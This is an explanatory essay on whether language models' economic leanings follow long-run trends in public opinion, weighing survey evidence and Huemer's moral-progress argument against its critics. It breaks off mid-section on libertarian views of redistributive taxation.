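# The economic leanings of language models and the long-run direction of economic opinion

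## What the question asks and how a lean could be compared with a trend

Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. People consult them about politics, and researchers have given them the kind of questionnaire that political scientists give to voters. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) report in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* that earlier studies usually found liberal or progressive positions. Tests also often place the models left of centre on taxation, redistribution and regulation. On some moral questions, such as slavery, torture and votes for women, the models take the side that opinion reached over the last few centuries, and their answers cause no dispute. It is much less clear whether their economic answers also follow a long-run trend in opinion.

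The statement "the government should reduce differences in income levels" shows the difficulty. The European Social Survey, which has interviewed people face to face every two years since 2002, offers five replies to it, from "agree strongly" (scored 1) to "disagree strongly" (scored 5). Becchetti and Solferino (2025), in *Unveiling Biases in AI*, put the statement to ChatGPT thirty times and got an average of 1.70, between "agree strongly" and "agree". Voxdash's *Government should reduce differences in income levels* (2022) republishes the replies of about 36,000 people, apparently from the tenth round of the same survey: 32% agreed strongly, 42% agreed and 10% disagreed. The replies average 2.07, so ChatGPT agreed more strongly than the survey's respondents by about 0.4 of a point.

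The same survey includes a statement on a different subject, that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. ChatGPT gave the most accepting answer all thirty times. According to Voxdash's *Gays and lesbians free to live life as they wish* (2022), 69% of the public agreed and 15% disagreed.

A large majority agrees with each statement, and ChatGPT agrees more, but the history of opinion on the two is quite different. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, a survey of the philosophical literature, recall that homosexuality counted as a crime two hundred years ago and that gay rights are now firmly established in some countries. *Social cohesion and inclusive participation in a polarised Europe* (2025), a report by the European Union agency Eurofound, counts tolerance of gay men and lesbians among the values that rose after the cultural revolutions of the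 1960s and 1970s. By contrast, Kudrnáč and Petrúšek (2023), in *Welfare Regimes and Support for Income Redistribution in Europe*, followed attitudes to redistribution in 18 European countries from 2002 to 2019, through a deep recession and a rise in income inequality, and call them "relatively stable". Anyone claiming that a model's economic views follow the long-run trend in opinion has to account for that difference first.

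### Two scales, and opinion apart from policy

People on the economic left favour more redistribution, public provision and regulation, while those on the economic right favour lower taxes, private provision and market allocation. Social questions, which some authors call cultural, concern matters such as sexuality, religion, punishment and the authority of tradition. A person can be on the left on economic questions and on the right on social ones, or the reverse. A churchgoing trade unionist may want higher taxes on the rich and a stricter abortion law, while the owner of a software firm may want neither. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) scores models separately on the economic and social dimensions, drawing on research which found that two left-right dimensions describe the ideology of the American public better than one.

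The Political Compass Test, the most common questionnaire in this research, also scores economic and social views on separate axes. It has 62 statements, each with four possible replies and no neutral option. Using a reverse-engineered version of the scoring, Gurgurov and colleagues calculate a model's economic score from its replies to just 17 weighted statements and its social score from the other 45, then rescale both to run from −10 to +10. Faulborn and colleagues object that the test's makers published little about how they developed or tested the statements, and that some of the wording pushes respondents towards one reply. Sorting statements into economic and social also takes judgement. When two members of Faulborn's team independently labelled 89 statements, their agreement score was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

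Separating the economic scale from the social one matters a great deal for any comparison with history, because opinion has often moved a long way on social questions and may not have moved at all on economic ones. A test that averages the two scales would then show a model leaning in the direction of the historical trend only because of its answers to the social questions. There are signs that the two scales also behave differently in the models. Becchetti and Solferino compared where ChatGPT placed itself on a left-right scale with the positions of Europeans who answered as it did. On civil rights, those Europeans stood far to the left of ChatGPT's own placement, while on the size of government the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

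Opinion, or what people say they want, is also distinct from policy, or what governments do, and either can change without the other. In the same European data, about three quarters of respondents wanted government to reduce income differences. Asked whether their own government takes measures to do so, on a scale from 0 ("does not apply at all") to 10 ("applies completely"), half chose a number below 5, according to Voxdash's *In country the government takes measures to reduce differences in income levels* (2022). These answers measure perceptions of policy rather than policy itself, but they show how much what people want can differ from what they think they are getting. The Eurofound report describes pro-market reforms spreading around the world after the Cold War, but the reforms alone are not enough to conclude that voters everywhere had stopped wanting redistribution.

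*Most Americans dislike income inequality*, published by Behavioral Scientist, describes the sociologist Leslie McCall's finding that many Americans regard income inequality as a problem but are unsure that they want government to solve it. The same person can therefore answer a question about inequality differently from a question about government action. A model's reply to a survey question is a statement of opinion, so its natural comparison is with the public's replies to that same question over the years.

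### A position and a slope

A model's *lean* is its position relative to the midpoint of a test's scale. Faulborn and colleagues, for example, take the share of left-wing statements that a model agrees with and subtract the share it disagrees with. They do the same for right-wing statements, then subtract the left figure from the right one and halve the result. The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and zero means that the model agrees with both sides' statements equally. The calculation uses no data on voters, so a country's public would not necessarily score zero.

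The *skew* is the gap between a model's answer and a named public's answer to the same question. On the European income statement, the skew is much smaller than the lean. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so ChatGPT's average of 1.70 is a lean of 1.30 points to the left. The public's score of 2.07 is 0.93 points to the left, so Europeans share most of ChatGPT's lean, and the skew is the remaining 0.37 points.

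Neither number can match a trend by itself, because each describes a position at one moment. A trend is a slope: it describes how the public's position changes from year to year. *Direction* means a slope that keeps its sign over decades, as opposed to a cycle or a flat line. To compare a skew with a direction one needs two numbers for each question:

- *m*, the model's answer minus the public's present answer;
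- *s*, the yearly change in the public's answer.

The skew runs with history if *m* and *s* have the same sign and against it if their signs differ, provided *s* is clearly not zero. If *s* is about zero, there is no trend to compare the skew with, however large *m* is.

The following example uses two invented items and invented figures. Item A reads "An employer should not be free to dismiss a woman because she has married" and item B reads "The government should raise the top rate of income tax". The model's answer to each is the percentage of repeated runs in which it agrees.

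| | Invented item A | Invented item B |
|---|---|---|
| Public agreeing 40 years ago | 40% | 52% |
| Public agreeing today | 80% | 53% |
| *s*, points per year | +1.0 | +0.025 |
| Model agreeing | 95% | 85% |
| *m*, points | +15 | +32 |

Suppose also that each survey has a margin of error of 3 points. The difference between two surveys then has a margin of about 4.2 points, or roughly 0.1 of a point per year over 40 years. Item A's slope is ten times that yearly margin. Item B's slope is only a quarter of it, so the true slope could as easily be slightly negative. The model's skew on item A is therefore in the same direction as the long-run trend, but there is no clear trend to compare with its skew on item B, which is twice as large.

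Dividing *m* by *s* makes the contrast plainer. On item A the model stands where the public would arrive in 15 years if the slope held. On item B the same division gives 1,280 years, and no one should take that for a forecast. (Item B has a further trap in the word "raise". It measures a relative preference, a wish for more than the government now does, and this can stay flat while the absolute amount of tax that people want goes up.)

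To be compared fairly, the model and the public must get the same question wording and the same set of replies. In January 2024 the pollster Verasight, in *Nearly half of Americans favor government action on income inequality*, found 48% in favour of the government trying to reduce the income gap between the richest and poorest households, 25% against and 26% neutral. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asks a similar question on a seven-point scale. Its unweighted counts for 2024, given in *eqwlth*, a page named after the survey's code for the question, show 54% on the side of government action, 31% on the other side and 15% in the middle. The two surveys measured much the same opinion in the same year, but their figures for support differ by six points, and a modest skew in a model's answers could be no bigger than that.

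The choice of years matters even more. In the *eqwlth* counts, the share favouring government action was 48% in 1978, 42% in 2010 and 54% in 2024. The slope is −0.2 points a year from 1978 to 2010, +0.9 from 2010 to 2024, and +0.1 over the whole period. An analyst can therefore get either sign by choosing the years. Part of the latest rise may also come from a change of method, since some respondents have answered on the web from 2021 onwards. A slope should count as a direction only if its sign stays the same under reasonable changes to the start and end dates.

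Finally, the test is uninformative once a change in opinion is complete. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, so the public's answer has stopped moving, the model's answer matches it, and *m* and *s* are both near zero. For slavery or women's suffrage, one has to look back over the centuries in which opinion was changing and check whether the model holds the view that opinion eventually reached, which it does. The *m* and *s* test is for questions on which people still disagree, which includes most economic questions.

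Applied loosely to the two European statements, the comparison gives mixed results. ChatGPT's skew on gay men and lesbians is in the same direction as the long-run change in public opinion, though its size is uncertain because Becchetti and Solferino list a six-point scale for that statement, while the public had five replies. ChatGPT's skew on income differences is to the left, but public opinion on that statement showed little trend from 2002 to 2019. This evidence is limited because it covers only one chatbot and two statements.

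### What researchers have compared so far

No published study appears to have made this comparison on economic questions. The closest is Liu, Kaneko and Chu's *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). They used 75 questions asked in each of the last three waves of the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. They had models estimate the distribution of answers to each question, then compared the estimates with the real answers from each wave. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models whose results over time they report, the estimates were closest to the answers from the latest wave.

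This result is not enough to show that models lean in the direction opinion has been moving. The measure captures how far a model is from the average answers in each wave, but not in which direction. The latest wave will therefore be the best fit both for a model at today's average and for one well past it in the direction of change. The measure also pools all 75 questions, so a strong pattern on religion or gender could hide the absence of any pattern on taxes.

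Becchetti and Solferino separate inequality and the size of government from other subjects, but they pool the survey's waves and leave changes over time to later research. Other projects use models to estimate what people would say. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) describes a method for estimating answers in years when the General Social Survey left a question out, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) includes the income-differences question. Even if a model predicts the public's answer well, that doesn't show how it would answer when asked for its own view.

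Liu and colleagues suggest that models resemble the latest wave partly because the people who rate their answers during training hold present-day views. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it picks up opinions from what people have written. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using example answers and ratings, and the people who write and rate those answers can shift its opinions again.

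### What a match would leave open

If models' economic views were found to lean in the same direction as a clear, decades-long trend in opinion, that would show a resemblance but not whether the trend was good. Calling a change progress is a judgement, as Sauer and colleagues stress, and it needs a criterion. Philosophers have proposed several, including total happiness, respect for persons, a widening circle of beings whose interests count, and a list of capabilities that every person should have. Some avoid the problem by starting from changes that nearly everyone counts as progress, such as the end of slavery. Critics reply that this takes the present state of opinion for granted. The approach is also hard to apply to economics, where people disagree about which direction counts as progress.

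Progress in economic morals does not have to move opinion to the left, either. Sauer and colleagues list lending money at interest among the practices that people once condemned and now accept, along with sex outside marriage and interracial marriage. The acceptance of lending at interest was a move towards the market.

The models' economic lean can be read in three ways. The first is that it continues moral progress, a view that draws on the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument about the long drift of values towards liberalism. The second is that a leftward trend in economic opinion, if there is one, has no moral authority. The third is that the lean reflects the class and party whose views the models absorbed.

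The slope *s* matters more to some of these readings than to others. If it turns out to be near zero on most economic questions, no trend will support the moral-progress reading, and its defenders will have to argue from principle alone. Those who deny that the trend has any authority will have little to object to. The class-and-party reading would be unaffected, because it explains *m*.

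## The case that redistribution continues moral progress

The idea that values have drifted towards the truth comes from a dispute over whether moral truth exists. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Their opponents often answer with a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. They argue that emotion, upbringing and natural selection would have given people moral beliefs even if there were no moral facts. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, replies that none of these causes explains why nearly every society has become more liberal over the centuries.

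He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad ethical outlook rather than a party's programme, based on the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. He lists nine issues on which attitudes have become more liberal: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonization. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

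His argument has five steps.

1. On all nine issues, beliefs and practices have moved in the liberal direction.
2. The movement does not look random. The changes fit a single coherent outlook, they have kept the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly all societies.
3. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain the movement. If each issue had its own separate cultural cause, it would be a large coincidence that all nine moved the same way.
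4. If there are moral truths and people have some limited ability to grasp them, societies should begin with varied errors and slowly converge, as they did in astronomy and medicine.
5. The best explanation is therefore that liberalism is at least roughly correct and that people have gradually come to see this.

Huemer's explanation of abolition starts from the premise that slavery is unjust and adds two regularities: moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. Together these make abolition probable, without injustice having to act on the world like a force. Hardly anyone disputes the premise about slavery, but a similar explanation of the welfare state would need the premise that leaving people without public support is seriously unjust, and people disagree about that.

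Economic policy is not among the nine issues. The definition of liberalism doesn't settle whether redistribution is liberal, since equality and dignity can support a welfare state while opposition to coercion can support an objection to the taxes that pay for it. Huemer later argued, as Sauer and colleagues note, that his account does not extend to redistribution and regulation. Anyone who uses it to read the models' economic lean as moral progress is therefore extending it further than he does.

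### Civil, political and social rights

The British sociologist T. H. Marshall supplied the best material for the argument that redistribution continues moral progress in "Citizenship and Social Class", lectures he gave in Cambridge in 1949. He divided citizenship into three sets of rights and dated each to the century when it took shape in Britain. He placed civil rights, such as personal liberty, free speech, property and access to the courts, mainly in the eighteenth century, political rights, chiefly the right to vote and hold office, in the nineteenth, and social rights in the twentieth. Social rights range from basic economic security to a full share in the life of the society, and schools and social services provide them.

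Much of Huemer's list fits Marshall's first two stages. The end of slavery and torture secured civil rights, and democracy and women's suffrage extended political rights. On the extended argument, social rights are the next stage.

In this argument, social rights continue the earlier ones because people need some material security to use their other rights, not merely because social rights came later. A labourer who cannot pay a lawyer has the same right to sue as his employer, but much less chance of using it. Marshall pointed to the English poor law of the nineteenth century, under which people who entered the workhouse gave up their personal liberty and lost any right to vote. A social right lets people claim support while remaining full citizens.

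The extension can then be put like this:

1. Persons are moral equals, and a state owes each of its members equal respect.
2. People who are destitute, or who depend on someone else's goodwill for food and shelter, cannot make full use of their civil and political rights and are easy to dominate.
3. Markets, families and charity leave some people in that position through no fault of their own.
4. A state that treats its members as equals must therefore guarantee them a minimum, and it has to tax those who have more in order to pay for it.

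The first step is Huemer's liberalism. The second and third are largely claims of fact, and plausible. Most of the resistance is to the fourth, partly from people who consider taxation itself coercion. Some evidence suggests that the conclusion has spread widely. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) rejects Huemer's inference, but he lists distributing resources to meet everyone's basic needs among the principles that people across cultures now generally support.

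The argument is stronger for the more modest aim of meeting basic needs than for making incomes equal. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer (2023) quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that growing acceptance of basic moral equality may be the most important form of moral progress. But he sets out a well-known objection to valuing economic equality for its own sake. If equality mattered in itself, a change that made the rich poorer and helped nobody would be an improvement in at least one respect. Many egalitarians therefore object to inequality because of its effects, such as humiliation, domination and unfair political influence. Sauer adds that disadvantages tend to cluster, as when someone loses a job, then health insurance, then a home. Marshall, too, thought equality of status more important than equality of income.

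This limits which of a model's answers the extension could support. The extension applies most directly to questions about poverty, health care, pensions and unemployment. It applies less directly to the European statement that government should reduce differences in income levels, because a country can guarantee a decent minimum and still have very rich people. It gives little support to either side on state ownership of industry or price regulation.

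### What surveys and policy should show

Huemer's three features can serve as the standard for economics as well. If social rights continue the same historical movement, the record should look roughly like this:

| Feature | Public opinion | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| The issues cohere | Support for pensions, health care and help for the poor rises together, and alongside support for equal rights | Countries that extend civil and political rights go on to build several kinds of social protection |
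| The direction lasts | The slope *s* points left over many decades, under any reasonable choice of years | Provision grows under governments of different parties, and cuts do not last |
| Nearly all societies move | The slope points left in rich and poor countries, and on every continent | Countries with very different histories adopt similar guarantees |

The prediction about opinion concerns absolute preferences, which can rise while relative ones stay flat. The stability of European attitudes from 2002 to 2019 therefore does not refute the extension, but it does not support it either. Defenders of the extension cannot simply reply that seventeen years is too short a period, because Huemer holds that liberalization has sped up over the last fifty years.

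Policy is an imperfect guide to values. Cofnas points out that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, but no one would claim that Americans now disapprove of murder more strongly. Welfare spending can also rise without any change in values, because an ageing population draws more in pensions under the same rules.

Two facts fit the standard poorly. On most of the nine issues, the losing side has almost vanished from respectable politics. Support for the workhouse has almost vanished too, but large parties still commonly favor lower taxes and smaller government. Marshall's history also includes a reversal. Older forms of poor relief gave people a kind of social right, which shrank almost to nothing in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries before the modern welfare state appeared.

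### Reformers and educated opinion

Most people take their values from the society around them, so Huemer needs to explain how a society could move towards moral truth. He assumes that people have some capacity to reason about right and wrong, and that emotion, desire and culture distort this reasoning, though less in some people than in others. He adds that people can move a short way from their culture's values much more easily than a long way. People who notice a moral error therefore tend to adopt a position slightly better than the prevailing one. For example, John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought that oaths could not bind them. Once society had accepted Locke's position, reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too.

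On Huemer's account, reformers tend to win for two reasons. First, they argue better than their opponents, because it takes better reasoning and less bias than average to see a moral error. Second, they have more influence, because the intelligence and reflectiveness that expose moral errors also help people become authors, professors and other intellectuals, or business and political leaders. Huemer expects reformers to be overrepresented in these positions. In his example, a talented writer who wants more tolerance of homosexuality will have more effect on society than a steelworker who wants attitudes to stay as they are.

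If the mechanism is right, progress will look like a gap between educated and public opinion, with the public following later. Suppose the models' economic answers turn out to resemble those of graduates more than those of the public as a whole. This resemblance is about equally probable whether graduates are ahead of the public in recognizing a moral truth or the models have merely absorbed the outlook of a social class. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, so the resemblance does not by itself count against the view that the models' answers reflect moral progress.

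It does not count in favour either. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether the public later adopts the educated view, and whether educated people hold it even when it costs them money.

Huemer's mechanism is also harder to apply to taxes than to torture, because his likely reformers include both professors and business leaders, who often disagree about taxation and regulation. His account doesn't show which group is ahead. Gifted authors haven't reliably been liberal either. His own examples of illiberal opinion include Aristotle's views on capturing slaves and Friedrich Nietzsche's and Émile Zola's praise of war. Huemer needs only a general tendency, but that is weak evidence about any single question.

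Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, has a more basic objection. He argues that history mostly shows interest groups demanding their due. If reformers were like scientists discovering truths that are hard to see, it should instead show small groups of moral experts debating those truths. Cofnas gives the example of Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts who heard a reading of the state's new constitution in 1780, with its promise that all men are born free and equal, and successfully sued for her freedom. If economic reform works in the same way, trade unionists and tenants are more likely to drive it than professors.

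### Rival explanations and the growth of welfare spending

Hopster, Cofnas and the economist Robin Hanson all try to explain liberalization without appealing to moral truth. Their explanations could undermine the inference from "opinion has long moved this way" to "this way is right", and a historical trend can support a position on economic questions only if that inference holds. But the explanations do not show that liberalization was bad. Sauer believes that moral progress is real and that it requires no moral facts independent of human minds. A supporter of the welfare state could also accept all three explanations and still defend social rights on their merits.

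Hopster disputes the claim of coincidence, arguing that the nine issues have entangled histories and did not move independently. Slavery was often a racist practice, and decolonization helped to spread democracy. Movements borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and societies copied and put pressure on one another. Many countries also grew richer, industrialized and adopted similar technology at about the same time. Huemer had considered the idea that slavery ended because it suited industrial economies badly, but objected that women's suffrage, torture and the other issues would each need a separate economic explanation. Hopster replies that the same economic changes can underlie many moral ones. He cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who found that moral arguments against slavery were familiar long before they succeeded, and that abolition became feasible once wage labour offered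 a competitive alternative.

A realist can respond that contact between societies explains why they moved together but not why they moved towards equality. Hopster agrees that direct influence doesn't explain the direction, and attributes it instead to the function of moral norms. Societies with similar problems tend to find similar solutions, and liberal norms help people of different backgrounds cooperate in a globalizing economy.

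Welfare spending fits this pattern. Industrial workers who fall ill, lose their jobs or grow old usually have no land to live on, so every industrial country faces the same problem, and public insurance is one obvious answer. Spending could then rise in country after country without anyone making a moral discovery. Governments also influence one another, which weakens the evidence from how many of them agree. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, includes a right to social security. If fifty governments build welfare programmes partly because of a declaration they negotiated together, their choices are not fifty independent confirmations that such programmes are just.

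Cofnas explains the rise of liberalism by self-interest and empathy. Most people have always disliked violence and mistreatment by the powerful, and when majorities gain political influence they tend to protect themselves. As societies grow safer, people also become more sensitive to suffering and extend their sympathy further. Cofnas thinks equality has a much longer history than Huemer allows. He reports that nomadic foragers let no man give orders to another and had strict rules for sharing meat, and he calls their societies quasi-socialist. Farming then brought back hierarchy. On this view, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement, and economic sharing is one of its oldest parts.

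Realists can answer that empathy is one way people perceive moral truth. Cofnas replies that natural selection adequately explains empathy, because helping relatives and exchanging favours were advantageous, so realists need a separate reason to trust it. Realists can also point to concern for animals, which empathy explains but self-interest does not, because animals cannot campaign for themselves and people do not benefit from treating them well.

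Cofnas's account implies that redistribution should grow once poorer people can vote, and that it should largely stop at the border, because foreigners can't vote. He notes that the United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much and only 6% thought it was too little. If belief in the equality of persons were the main force behind the welfare state, we would expect more concern for the foreign poor. Huemer regards the preference for compatriots as a bias that is slowly weakening, so he could say that the welfare state, like Locke, has gone only part of the way. Rising public support for foreign aid would be evidence for the progress reading, since most voters gain little from that aid.

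Hanson gives the simplest explanation in the blog post *Testing Moral Progress*, where he argues that national wealth drives the change in values. He reports that one of the two main factors by which national values vary correlates strongly with average wealth. Nations score higher on this factor as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the factor. Yet within a nation, the people who hold these values are not richer on average.

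That last finding helps Hanson answer one of Huemer's arguments. Huemer doubts that comfort makes people liberal, because the aristocrats of the past were comfortable and oppressed everyone else. The aristocrats are not a counterexample if the effect depends on the wealth of the whole society. Huemer considers that version too, but only as a theory about a gene that responds to a society's prosperity, and he objects that evolution had no time to produce one. Hanson thinks we can accept that the effect exists without first tracing it to genes.

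He also objects that the record shows a steady trend, while rational moral learning should produce a random walk. Rational people do not change their minds in a direction they can foresee. Someone who expects to be 80% confident of a claim next year, once the evidence is in, should be 80% confident of it today. Huemer's account contains a possible answer, which is that his reformers are not ideal learners. Culture holds them close to the views of their time, so their corrections are small and tend to go the same way.

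Welfare spending also grows with national income, which makes it poor evidence for choosing between wealth and moral insight. Hanson gives medicine as a parallel: richer societies spend a larger share of their income on it, although richer people within a society spend a smaller share. A simple equation shows what one would have to find out:

*w* = *a* + *b* · log(*y*) + *c* · *t*

Here *w* is the share of national income that a country spends on welfare, *y* is its income per person and *t* is the year. If wealth alone explains the rise in welfare spending, *b* is positive and *c* is close to zero. If people are also learning something about justice, *c* should be positive, so a country reaching Britain's 1950 income today would spend a larger share of it on welfare than Britain did then. A positive *c* would not prove moral learning, because later countries can copy earlier ones, as Hopster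 would expect, and populations have aged. But a *c* near zero would remove most of the support that rising spending could give the progress reading.

Even then, its defenders could reply that poor countries may have recognized the claims of the old and the sick all along but lacked the money to meet them. Sauer, drawing on the economist Tyler Cowen, argues that growth spares societies painful trade-offs and lets them respect more rights. The link between wealth and welfare would then be consistent with the view that social rights are just, but the growth in spending would not support that view, which would rest on the argument from moral equality alone.

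## The case that a leftward trend in economics is not moral progress

In 2019, Huemer explained why he rejected extending his argument to economics. He granted that liberal democracies had moved strongly towards regulation and the redistribution of wealth in recent decades, but denied that this showed that extensive regulation and redistribution are objectively good. He argued that these trends differ from earlier moral progress in important ways, and that because of these differences, they can be explained satisfactorily without appealing to moral truth. He assumed that the trend was real, which the historical record may or may not support.

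Like the rival explanations of liberalization, this argument removes a piece of evidence without showing that redistribution is unjust. A debunking explanation works by raising the probability that a policy would be adopted even if it were unjust. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone is 50% confident that a welfare programme is just. If a just programme had a 60% chance of adoption and an unjust one a 20% chance, learning that the country adopted it should raise that confidence to 75%. If the chances were instead 95% and 90%, because enough voters stood to gain either way, the same news should raise it only to 51%.

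### How the economic trend differs

In a passage that *Testing Moral Progress* quotes, Huemer traces liberalization over millennia and across virtually every country, but he describes the economic trend as one of recent decades in liberal democracies. Countries with similar institutions provide fewer independent cases, and a trend that has lasted a few decades is more likely to reverse than one that has lasted millennia.

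Even a long trend can reverse. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue between two invented speakers, points out that Western countries did little colonizing before about 1450 and then colonized for five hundred years. Someone using Huemer's method in 1750 might have concluded that colonialism was objectively right. In Overcoming Bias' *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, Robin Hanson suggests that some apparent progress is drift that looks like improvement because people judge the past by present standards.

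The colonial example is awkward for Huemer too, since his list includes decolonization, which is only a few decades old. He could answer that decolonization fits with abolition and women's suffrage, whereas colonialism did not. But then his argument depends much more on how well the changes fit together than on how long they have lasted, and defenders of social rights also claim that their cause fits with the earlier reforms.

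A third difference supports Huemer's conclusion more strongly. Enslaved people and women could not vote for their own freedom or suffrage, so people who already had power had to give some of it up. Pensioners and the unemployed, by contrast, can vote for the benefits they receive, and firms can lobby for rules that hamper their competitors. The interests of those who made the change therefore explain economic policy more easily than they explain abolition or women's suffrage.

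### Officials, voters and the growth of government

In a passage from his later book *Progressive Myths*, reproduced by Cafe Hayek (2024), Huemer argues that the way officials are selected and the incentives they face predict their behaviour better than their official duties do. Regulators whose rule raises prices without improving quality do not lose money or their jobs, and most of the public never finds out.

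This is a better explanation of why bad rules survive than of why the number of rules grows, because officials presumably had much the same incentives when there were fewer rules. A ratchet could explain the growth. If each scandal produces new rules and nobody gains by removing old ones, the total will rise even though incentives stay the same. But with a ratchet, large-scale deregulation should be rare, so every wave of deregulation is evidence against one.

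Voters may also support the welfare state because they think it is right. Anthony de Jasay, a critic of the state, doubted that moral norms were strong enough to restrain the interests that drive politics. In a reply summarized in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of Interest* (2008), the philosopher Gerald Gaus distinguished conventional rules, which an authority may change without complaint, from moral rules, which it may not. He argued that constitutional limits on government fail when people see them as conventional and inconsistent with moral rules that evolved biologically and culturally.

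If Gaus is right, an explanation based only on interests is incomplete. The debunker would also have to explain the moral beliefs, perhaps by the evolution of sharing among foragers. That would be awkward for Huemer, who argued in 2016 that biology and culture could not adequately explain the spread of liberal beliefs.

### Applying the explanation to markets

Interest groups support market liberalization, meaning the removal of tariffs, price controls, state ownership and limits on entry or finance, just as they support redistribution. In *The Dead End of Small Government*, Brink Lindsey (2020) describes the interests behind liberalization, drawing on more than two decades at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He says that the American public strongly supports higher taxes on the rich, but that Republican politicians keep cutting taxes because the rich favour it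 and their donations sustain the party and its allied think tanks.

Lindsey distinguishes rules that impose costs on business to protect health, safety or the environment from rules that impose costs on everyone else to protect established firms from competition. Someone who believed in free markets would oppose many rules of the second kind. But Lindsey finds that Republican politicians mostly attack the first kind and leave the second alone, which is what one would expect if business lobbies were setting the agenda.

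The same test applies to the welfare state. If concern for the worst-off mainly drove it, programmes for the poor should be the most secure. Yet in Lindsey's account the secure programmes are Social Security, Medicare and unemployment insurance, which serve the middle class. President George W. Bush's 2005 proposal to privatize part of Social Security failed, and when politicians criticize public spending, they mainly criticize programmes limited to people on low incomes. The United States also delivers much of its social support through tax deductions, which are worth most to people in higher tax brackets. This evidence comes from one country, and Lindsey is arguing against his former allies, but it suggests that interests have shaped American welfare policy as well as tax cuts.

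Some regulation isn't redistributive. The Nation's *How the State Can Make Inequality Worse* argues that state licensing boards regularly act as extensions of the professions they are supposed to regulate. Such boards can move income upwards, so more regulation does not always serve the aims of the left.

Regulation and redistribution may not rise together. Lindsey cited evidence that governments which spend more are less prone to "capture", the use of public power by the interests it is meant to control. Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied in Cato Unbound (2018) that the data instead showed less regulation where governments spent more. He thought this pattern came mostly from poor countries, many of which regulate heavily but cannot raise much revenue. If so, Huemer's trend towards regulation and redistribution may be two trends that need separate explanations.

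Defenders of markets have a good reply to the charge of symmetry. When a tariff falls, millions of shoppers each save a little, while the firms and workers who lose protection know who they are and can organize. A theory based on organized interests therefore predicts that the tariff will usually survive. When it falls anyway, people may have learned something. But they may have learned only a fact, such as that price controls cause shortages. A person can accept that fact without changing their view of what society owes the poor, so this kind of learning is not moral progress in Huemer's sense.

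Defenders of redistribution can make a similar reply. Some public money goes to young children and severely disabled people, who have little or no political power. Their own votes cannot explain that spending, but other people's sympathy might.

### Applying the explanation to abolition and suffrage

Interests may also explain much of Huemer's own list. Cofnas argues that when groups promote moral beliefs that suit them, political power decides which belief wins. American colonists declared all men equal while keeping slaves. French revolutionaries proclaimed liberty and equality, but in 1793 they banned women's clubs and executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas questions whether these revolutionaries had recognized a truth about equality, since they failed to apply it to other groups.

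*Contra Huemer On Morals* also argues that people's moral views depend partly on what they stand to lose by holding them. One of its speakers notes that the line between slavery's American opponents and its defenders roughly followed the climate in which cotton would grow, and that Northerners had much less to lose by condemning slavery. The speaker expects the same pattern with factory farming, which people will suddenly decide was wrong once they can buy meat grown in vats.

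Huemer expects moral correction to come in small steps, so a revolution that frees one group and neglects another would not surprise him. He could also point to people who supported reform but gained nothing from it. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for enslaved people, and it turned many readers with no stake in slavery against it. Cofnas explains such cases by empathy, but empathy for the poor would also explain part of the welfare state.

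To count abolition but not redistribution as evidence, Huemer must show that self-interest can explain pensions but not abolition. This is possible, because slaveholders lost far more than most taxpayers do and the enslaved had no votes. But the argument depends on how much the people who made each change gave up, which historians would have to establish case by case. It also weakens the case for counting market liberalization as evidence, since many of its promoters profited from it.

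Explaining a moral belief by self-interest may not debunk it. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas's explanation defeats Huemer's inference for the kind of moral realism on which moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants. On another kind, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, moral facts concern what people need to do to achieve their own ends, including those that come from sympathy. If oppressed people resist because they would be better off free, and oppressors give way because repression breeds unrest, then both are moving towards moral truth, as this theory defines it, by acting in their own interest.

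Arvan's theory is about liberal values in general, but it has consequences for economics. It can easily justify unemployment insurance, because almost any worker may lose a job. It can also justify voluntary trade, because both parties expect to gain. A permanent transfer from people who will never need one themselves is harder to justify, unless it secures social peace or the payers care about the recipients.

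Under some definitions, whether a reform counts as moral progress also depends on how it came about. Sauer and colleagues report that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count an improvement as moral progress only if people's moral capacities helped bring it about. On that definition, a pension system that politicians built only to win votes is not moral progress, however much good it does, and neither is prosperity that comes from traders pursuing profit. Others count any morally desirable change as moral progress, so both could qualify under their definition.

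### Whether redistributive taxation is gratuitous coercion

Libertarians conclude that redistribution conflicts with the clause against gratuitous coercion in Huemer's definition of liberalism, because taxes are compulsory. According to a summary by Lindsey quoted in Mises Wire's *Libertarianism at the Brink*, the underlying view of property, which Robert Nozick did much to shape, is that people own themselves and their possessions whether or not any government recognizes that ownership.

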